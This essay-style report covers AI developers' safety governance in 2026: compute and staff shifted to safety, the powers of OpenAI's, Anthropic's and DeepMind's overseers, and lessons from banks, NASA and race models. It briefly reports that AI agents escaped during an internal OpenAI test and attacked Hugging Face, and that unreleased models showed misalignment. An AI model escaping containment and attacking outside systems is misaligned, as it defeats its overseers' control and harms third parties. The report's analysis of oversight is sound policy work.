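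In the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI also aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, by July 2027, which is now seven months away. It called this a goal and admitted that it might fail. It also set an unusually demanding test, since the evidence would have to convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. In August 2026 Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", so the company still seems a long way from passing that test.

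### OpenAI's shift of compute in 2026

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began moving resources to safety, though it had not promised a share of them in advance. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the shift along with the company's pause in training. Altman told Heath, "We've shifted a lot of compute" (quoted by thezvi). The compute went to alignment research and new systems for monitoring models. The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* reports that researchers moved as well.

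Even a small percentage of OpenAI's present compute would be a lot. Shifting 5 to 10 percent of its 2025 fleet would move between 85,000 and 170,000 H100 equivalents, which is four to eight times the fifth of its 2023 capacity that the old pledge might have covered. One year at 5 percent would provide about as much compute as the pledge would have over four years under the table's second reading.

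To confirm the shift, someone would have to compare OpenAI's job logs from a few weeks before July with those from several months afterwards. The comparison should use chip-hours as well as percentages. In August, OpenAI left many of its Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. Safety's share of active compute would therefore have risen during those weeks even without extra chips.

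The logs should also list alignment research and monitoring separately. Altman mentioned both, but most of the shift may have gone to monitoring and only a little to research on how to make models behave better. Both are useful, but only the research would continue the work for which OpenAI created Superalignment.

Researchers who move into safety work may also be replacing people who left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several people who recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. A headcount of safety staff before and after the shift would show the net change, but not how much experience the company had lost.

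The commitment could also be brief. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' efforts would depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. thezvi considers the slowdown a substantial step even though outsiders cannot verify its effect. This seems about right, because OpenAI's pause and monitoring rules are specific enough that employees would notice if they were fictitious, but outsiders cannot tell how much compute "a lot" was or how long it was used for safety work.

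### Anthropic's staff moves and training delay

Anthropic has announced two rounds of staff moves. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work, starting in April. On 30 November, Amodei announced a second round, mostly from the teams that train and run the models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were joining them.

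These numbers are more informative than "a lot of compute", but without a total headcount they don't show what share of staff was moved. A hundred people would be 10 percent of a technical staff of 1,000 but 2 percent of a staff of 5,000. The two rounds also don't necessarily add up to 250 people now working on safety, because the first round went to security, which is only partly safety work, and some of those engineers may have moved again.

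Anthropic's personnel records could confirm that the transfers happened. A good check would also establish whether the transferred staff were still doing safety work after six months, using the cost codes on their time, and whether Anthropic had filled their old posts. If it had, safety would have gained 100 people without capability research shrinking, which is still an improvement but a smaller change in priorities than the announcement implies. The check should include the compute assigned to the new arrivals, since even Leike's team of about 25 people ran short of chips.

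In the same announcement, Anthropic postponed *pre-training* of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said the delay would be at least six weeks and that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

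Confirming the delay requires a record of what Anthropic planned before it decided to wait, because large training runs can start late for ordinary reasons, such as delayed chip deliveries. If Anthropic's October schedule had the run starting in mid-November with the data and chips ready, the delay was a real sacrifice, but if the run was already going to slip until Christmas, waiting for safety reasons added only a couple of weeks. METR's six embedded staff could probably establish this by reading the schedule and interviewing the people who wrote it, though their agreement does not specifically include this task.

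How Anthropic used the chips reserved for the run also matters. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. If those projects used all the reserved chips for capability research, Anthropic delayed one model but may have sped up the next. A compute account for November and December would show how the chips were used.

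Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while it continued testing. Customers can eventually see that a release was postponed, but only insiders can see a limit on internal use. The company could easily check that limit by searching its logs for jobs that used the model.

The most precise measure, though a smaller one, is Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances its capabilities to help develop a more powerful one, so that researchers can examine it first. To check this, an auditor would need only the dates when each model finished training and when it was first used to help develop a successor. The two weeks are meant as a start, and Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. But it is unclear how firm the promise is. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced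 AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will implement the waiting period, whereas Sambad English describes it as an experiment, which the company could end at any time.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. Anthropic's delay came later and at least has an announced length, which Amodei has promised to extend if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Outsiders will be able to see whether training starts then, but they cannot judge whether Anthropic has met its own condition unless it publishes the standard beforehand.

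## Whether internal overseers can resist management

Jan Leike reportedly complained about missing compute to Mira Murati, who had been involved in refusing it, according to people familiar with his team. An independent overseer would have given him someone else to complain to, but that helps only if management cannot ignore or dismiss the overseer. An overseer's ability to resist management depends on who appoints it, what it can see, what it can stop and who can remove it.

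### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as an overseer can have. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company. They could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence, but he returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Two of the three outside directors who had voted against Altman resigned.

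More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which also supplied the company's chips. If the directors had insisted on their decision, they would have risked losing most of the company.

The board also knew less about the company than one would expect from its powers. Helen Toner, one of the directors who resigned, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board this poorly informed is unlikely to learn that a safety team is short of chips.

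The episode is weaker evidence about whether directors could stop a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also told staff little about their reasons. Employees might have reacted differently to a specific safety finding, though they would have had just as much equity to lose.

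OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left that September. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The company's directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the change on certain conditions. The safety committee belongs to the foundation and reviews safety practices across the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a release that is allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe the board's meetings.

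This is a substantial power, and Altman can't abolish the committee by reorganising his staff. But the foundation's directors choose the committee's members, and when the agreement took effect nearly all of those directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has pointed out this overlap. He told Fortune in June 2026 that if the structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

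The power to halt a release also does little about problems that arise earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test, and a safety team can be short of compute for years without any particular release depending on that shortage. The committee could demand more compute for safety as a safeguard, but management would still have to provide the chips.

### The preparedness team

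Directors depend on employees to tell them how dangerous a model is. At OpenAI, the preparedness team did much of this work. It assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and explained that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. The disagreement is mainly about whether they still form a team.

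Before the denial, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reported that the company attributed the disbanding to streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

Under the new arrangement, a biologist who works alongside the people training a model may notice a problem sooner than one in a separate department. But no single team now has the whole picture, so the board relies more on Jain for it.

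It also matters whom she reports to. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the departing head's role would pass to an executive in charge of both research and safety. If OpenAI still combines those responsibilities at a higher level, the executive who receives a warning also runs the research that the warning might delay. The EU code's standard route for large companies gives those two jobs to different people.

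OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams within about two years, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness since February, stayed to work on AI that improves itself. Each change may have had a sensible reason, but an employee thinking of challenging a research lead will have noticed that these teams do not last long.

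### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Control of Anthropic is divided between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders, according to the company's prospectus. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* states that the trustees are financially disinterested and elect their own successors, so management does not appoint them. The founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to vote that share. Any four founders can therefore control it while all seven remain.

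Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains how Anthropic's seven directors are chosen. The trust chooses three outright. The founders and other shareholders elect three more, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) simplified these terms, reporting that the trust elects four directors.

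Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run a nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power was meant to restrain the company's leaders, but it has helped one of them gain a say over the deciding seat.

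The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, even if they conclude that safety research is not getting the compute it needs and that he should go. Anthropic said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. The trustees can urge the board to dismiss him and replace any of their own three directors who refuses. If the three directors elected by shareholders vote against dismissal, the seventh director has the deciding vote, and the trustees cannot replace that person without the committee's consent.

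The founders cannot fill the seventh seat alone either, because the trust must nominate someone. But if neither side wins, the chief executive stays in office and the research leads keep allocating chips as before.

The trust could also win a vote and be overruled later. thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees receive a separate class of shares with votes on special matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

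Investors had a similar power under the original terms. Lawyers who helped design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent. Giving employees a say may make it harder for investors to weaken the trust, but it doesn't protect the trustees if employees side with management, as they did at OpenAI.

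Founder control does protect safety work from shareholders. Public investors can never hold more than 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. According to the prospectus, Anthropic made a commercial sacrifice by not developing image and video generators so that it could direct compute to "research and safety priorities". Shareholders can't force it to build them, but the founders could change their minds. The quoted phrase groups research with safety, so it's unclear from the phrase how much of the compute went to safety.

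The trustees have less information than management. The certificate that set up their powers entitled them to advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A research lead can move chips from a safety experiment to a training run without a board decision, so the trustees might never hear about it.

Trustees' independence also depends on their career plans. They hold no stake in the company, but a trustee who wants to work there later has a reason to avoid opposing its leaders. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before taking a job there would reduce that problem.

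At the time of the October filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know large organisations well, but they would need independent technical advice to judge whether a model is safe.

### The responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's management is unlikely to ignore Jared Kaplan, its responsible scaling officer. As a founder, he has one of the seven votes over the Class F share, which probably gives him more influence than any chief risk officer a developer could hire from outside.

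But he is not independent of management. Financial Express lists his holding at 242 million shares, including some options and stock awards. At the offering price of $83, that is worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but his remaining shares would still be worth about $4 billion. He may well put safety first anyway, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he does.

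When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic prompting techniques out of certain tests. Omitting them can make a test underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed little risk. The disclosure suggests that someone was checking the company's practice against its policy and could publish the findings. But it did Anthropic almost no harm, so it is weak evidence that the company would also report a breach that required it to withdraw a popular model.

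The trust has little formal control over the policy itself. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which announced the first version in 2023, said that the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust. Trustees could therefore object to a change but not veto it. If the same rule applied in February 2026, they could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause.

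### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and a separate AGI Safety Council, which is led by co-founder Shane Legg and covers risks from more advanced systems. The company's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires such bodies to review the plans for a model that reaches a dangerous threshold, and requires internal approval before its general release. The councils' members are executives and employees, so they can inform management but are not independent of it. Google has published little about how disagreements are resolved or whether a council has ever blocked a release.

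DeepMind spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give it more independence from its parent company, but Google ended the talks in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the test had not gone through the board beforehand. A body with the right to approve every release can still fail if nobody has to tell it about them. It needs its own access to a record, such as a deployment log, from which the product team can't omit a release.

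| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can stop | Who can remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Safety practices across the company | A release | The foundation's board |
| OpenAI's preparedness leaders | Management | Risks in their own subjects | Nothing by themselves | Management |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Reports, and notice of some board actions | Nothing directly, but it can replace three directors | Founders and employees together |
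| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | The company | Models, tests and safeguards | Training or release, subject to the chief executive | The company, though he also votes as a founder |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Plans for models that reach a threshold | Possibly a general release | Management |

Anthropic's trust is the only one of these bodies that chooses its own members, but it has the least direct power over models. The officer and committee that can stop a model are closer to the people who want to release it.

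### Evidence from banks

Some banks have had strong risk officers and others weak ones for long enough that researchers can compare them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large, listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010.

They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. It reflects whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflects whether the board's risk committee had a director with banking experience and how often the committee met.

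Companies with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower *tail risk*, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, companies with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

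The officers may not have caused the difference. A cautious chief executive might both lend carefully and promote the risk officer, in which case the promotion is only a sign of caution. But a bank that plans to take more risk might hire a stronger officer to manage it, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this partly by using the previous year's index, so that a bad year could not explain an earlier weakness in oversight. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture between banks. But if a new chief executive changes both the culture and the risk officer's rank, the two effects are still hard to separate. The results are fairly good evidence that strong oversight and lower risk go together, and weaker evidence that appointing a powerful risk officer could make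 a reckless bank safe.

AI developers could assess their own risk officers as the index does, by looking beyond written powers to pay and rank, which suggest how much weight colleagues give to what an officer says. Kaplan would presumably score very well on rank, while an outside hire with a small team might score badly despite an impressive mandate. However, because the index combines strength with independence, it cannot show how well an officer with plenty of strength but little independence would resist pressure.

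The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI developers. Banks share a business model and lose money when loans fail, so Ellul and Yerramilli could use common measures of risk and test them in a crisis. There are only a few leading AI developers, and much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Share prices may therefore not reflect the most important risks.

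### What NASA changed after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and its August 2003 report describes a problem much like the one facing an AI safety team.

The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. NASA was also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The investigators concluded that this pressure had influenced decisions about the shuttle, including how managers treated earlier foam strikes.

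During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove that it was safe. Without the images, they could not. The safety staff did little to help, and the programme they were supposed to check funded them.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every *waiver*, or permission to depart from one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

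NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, who gave named engineers authority over particular technical areas. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency soon replaced this system with one run largely through the engineering departments at its centres. Engineers could still take objections to headquarters without going through a programme manager, but the new system was less separate from the rest of NASA than the investigators had proposed.

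In June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after the accident, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded their opposition to launching because foam might still come off some parts of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely.

The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a risky decision can turn out well. But the system worked better than it had in 2003, because the objections reached the person in charge, who had to overrule them openly and take responsibility. An AI developer could require the same, with its risk officer's written objections going to the chief executive and the board before a release or a large training run.

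Safety teams at AI developers depend on research leads for chips, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. The board could keep an overseer from depending on research leads in the same way by reserving some compute for the overseer's own tests.

NASA's authority could check the shuttle against a long list of written requirements. AI developers have few such requirements for deciding whether a model is safe, so an officer's objection may come down to a judgement that management disputes. NASA also decided separately whether to launch each flight, whereas employees and AI agents may use a model for months before its release.

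A compute promise is closer to a NASA requirement. If an independent officer had been in charge of Harrow's promise to give safety 10 percent of its compute each quarter, the head of research would have needed a waiver in July, before he gave safety's chips to the next model. He would have had to explain why he needed the chips, and the officer could have refused. Only the board could have overruled the officer.

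## How commercial incentives differ between developers

An independent officer can hold a company to its safety commitments, but management decides how much to commit. That decision depends partly on who would pay for an accident, what the company rewards its managers for, and how close its rivals are.

### Harm that falls on other people

A developer pays for all of its safety work but would bear only part of the damage from a serious accident. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of an accident is 0.10 × e^(−s/2), where s is the developer's safety spending in billions of dollars. With no spending the chance is 10 percent, and each additional billion cuts the remaining chance by about 39 percent. An accident would cost society $500 billion, of which the developer would lose $50 billion through lawsuits and lost customers.

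A developer that cares only about money minimises its safety spending plus its own expected loss:

cost = s + 50 × 0.10 × e^(−s/2)

The developer stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar, at s = 2 × ln(50/20), or about $1.8 billion. If it bore the full $500 billion loss, it would spend 2 × ln(500/20), or about $6.4 billion.

| | Developer bears $50 billion | Developer bears $500 billion |
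|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $1.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Chance of an accident | 4% | 0.4% |
| Expected damage to society | $20 billion | $2 billion |

If the developer promises to spend $1.8 billion on safety and does so, its auditors, its board and any outside evaluator who checks the budget will correctly report full compliance. An accident would still be ten times as likely as it would be if the developer paid for all the damage. Someone other than the monitors has to assess whether the promised amount was large enough.

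Making developers liable for more of the damage would help, but each doubling of their loss adds only about $1.4 billion to safety spending in this example. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting all potential shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It could in principle pay for a $500 billion accident. A start-up worth $10 billion could not, and by this formula it would spend nothing on safety.

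The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If criminals steal a model and use it a year later, the victims may never learn which company built it. A self-interested company will therefore watch most closely for incidents that outsiders can connect to it.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Even a company that sets the right target may pay its managers in a way that leads them to miss it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. If time spent on one task leaves less for another, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the employer needs both tasks done and can't measure one at all, a fixed salary may be the best contract, even if the employer can measure the other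 perfectly.

A product launch has a date and soon has sales figures, while the benefit of safety work may be an accident that never happens. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, will pay its head of research a $2 million bonus if the next model launches by October. Another month of safety testing would create a 50 percent chance of missing that date, an expected loss to him of $1 million. Even if he isn't reckless, he could decide that the tests his staff have already done are probably enough.

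Holmström and Milgrom also found that employers do better when they put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company that followed this advice would keep safety work separate from product work and would not tie safety staff's pay to launches. It would also avoid making one executive responsible for both research and safety, an arrangement OpenAI reportedly adopted in July. However, safety staff who work apart from product teams may learn about problems later.

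### Racing

Competition adds further pressure, because a careful company may lose to a less careful one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first models of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The probability that its AI succeeds equals the team's safety level; otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

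Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster. A commercial firm that would go bankrupt if it lost might have a high e, while a firm that owned shares in the winner would have a lower one.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More rivals and more enmity (e) both reduce safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

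| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These risks of disaster are illustrations, not forecasts, but they point to a problem with public compute accounts, which reveal something about each company's progress. Companies already know roughly what their own models can do, so the relevant comparison is between the last two rows. At µ = 1, telling every team about the others' capability doesn't raise the risk and sometimes lowers it. But when capability counts for much more than cutting corners (µ = 4), two teams with e = 1 face a risk of 8 percent if each knows only its own capability and 23 percent if each also knows the other's, because a team takes risks when it sees a rival close behind.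 This is another reason to let auditors read the full log in confidence and publish only the safety figures.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited budgets instead of random capabilities. Each firm divides its budget between safety and speed, which raises its chance of being first. When the same total budget is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that withdrew would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe.

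Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but when there are few competitors, it can also make that AI safer. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. An unverified promise would not have this effect, so a leading developer may gain from letting outsiders check its figures.

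The gain from one lab holding back alone may be limited. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing labs and finds that when one holds back, its rivals slow only part of the way. In his model, a common limit on capability research, set to serve the labs' joint interests, lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to give a quarter of its compute to safety lowers that chance only to 53.6 percent, because the labs still gain as much from speed.

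Gan attributes most of the difference between racing and the common limit to the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest to the harm that each lab imposes on others. At a starting risk of 25 percent, though, the contest explains 44 percent of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes. He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and set the strength of the contest to produce that share, rather than measuring how strongly labs compete.

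Companies don't always have to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. In one equilibrium, evenly matched firms both pause when their models are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once the models are far ahead. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion because the teams they model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does later. Information can therefore help companies that are trying to hold back together, but harm those that are not.

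Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may release products too late because each waits to learn from its rivals' mistakes. But if the first to release gains a large advantage, they release too early.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers playing a simplified race tended to copy their rival's previous choice. They made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was highest, but that effect was small compared with its margin of error. The players did not have boards and lawyers as companies do, so this is weak evidence about AI developers.

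### Six developers compared

The pressures above are much stronger at some companies than at others. The ratings for new releases in this table are rough judgements.

| Developer | Owners | Main income | Need for new releases | Spending obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, founders, staff, Google and Amazon | Access to Claude | Very high | About $895 billion, nearly all for compute |
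| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation, staff, Microsoft and other investors | ChatGPT and sales to businesses | High | About $1.4 trillion over eight years, by Altman's count in November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | Google's advertising and cloud services | Moderate | Large, but Google has other income |
| Meta | Public shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg in control | Advertising | Fairly low | Large, but Meta has other income |
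| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX's rockets, satellite internet and rented chips | Moderate | Large, but Anthropic's rent offsets part of them |
| Moonshot | Founders and investors, including Alibaba | Access to its Kimi models | High | Not public |

**Anthropic** said in its draft prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases is necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Around 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use and can easily buy less.

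Anthropic's costs are much less flexible. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion, largely regardless of how much computing capacity it uses, according to figures in The Indian Express. Financial Express reports that management says the company has to expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

In September, ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The company said his call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That distinction is reasonable, but it also let Anthropic keep releasing products while it argued for restraint.

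Anthropic could easily afford a six-week delay, though investors might still punish one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it has since raised more than $107 billion. About half of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is roughly $100 billion a year, so the cash could cover about two years even without revenue.

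These incentives weaken stage gates most, because a reviewer who blocks a release threatens the company's main source of growth. But they support outside checks on published figures. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, advertises its concern for safety, and now has shareholders who can sue over false statements. The Federal Trade Commission also demanded information from it in October, and advocacy groups are suing it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the groups allege Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

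**OpenAI** showed how quickly a rival's success can affect research budgets. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models in independent tests. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times investigation carried in The Irish Times, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. They said researchers on other subjects were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas.

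Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, according to people close to him. Others familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach, which would be an ordinary reason to refuse. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI had turned away from long-term research and said such research still used most of the company's compute.

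Both accounts could be accurate if Chen counted work on future language models as long-term research. Neither measures safety spending. The closest case is Andrea Vallone's. She worked on protecting the mental health of users attached to ChatGPT, and two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission. But safety research, like the work that lost out, rarely improves the main product by the next quarter.

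OpenAI's August pause in training showed that it can also put safety ahead of growth, though the attack on Hugging Face may have made action hard to avoid.

OpenAI therefore has a commercial incentive to monitor for visible incidents, which can bring lawsuits such as California's and disrupt a stock market listing that may come in 2027. Its internal milestones for long-term safety research are weaker, because management can move them whenever ChatGPT needs more resources. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users may notice an unhelpful refusal, but they have almost no way to notice that a safety experiment was never run. Reserving a fixed share of compute for this research, with a log that an outsider can check, would therefore be most useful here.

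**Google DeepMind** depends less on its next model because Google earns most of its money from advertising and cloud services. Google also owns part of Anthropic and will receive at least $114.5 billion from it for computing. Google's "enmity" towards Anthropic, as Armstrong and colleagues use the term, should be fairly low because Google profits if Anthropic wins. Google is still in the race, and its Gemini 3 model prompted OpenAI's code red.

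A $400 million safety programme at DeepMind would hardly show in Alphabet's accounts, because it would be about 0.1 percent of the company's annual revenue of more than $400 billion. Financial reporting is therefore a weak check on DeepMind. Internal audit suits Google's incentives better, because Google has the money and staff for it and its cloud customers already expect evidence that controls work. A large safety failure could also cost Google far more in lawsuits and lost cloud business than the audit would. The auditors would need a separate compute account for DeepMind.

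**Meta** can pay for AI from advertising revenue, so it could postpone a model without running short of money. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders can't force him to postpone a model or release it sooner. Advertisers mainly want their brands kept away from offensive content, so they give Meta little reason to pay for research on controlling AI.

Lawsuits give Meta a reason to be careful about what staff write down. Dozens of US states sued the company in 2023 over harm to young users and drew on its internal documents. A frank list of unresolved safety findings could also help a future plaintiff, so Meta's lawyers may prefer that nobody keep one. That weakens self-monitoring through internal risk reports. Outside checks required by law would work better, because refusing to keep records would then be an offence.

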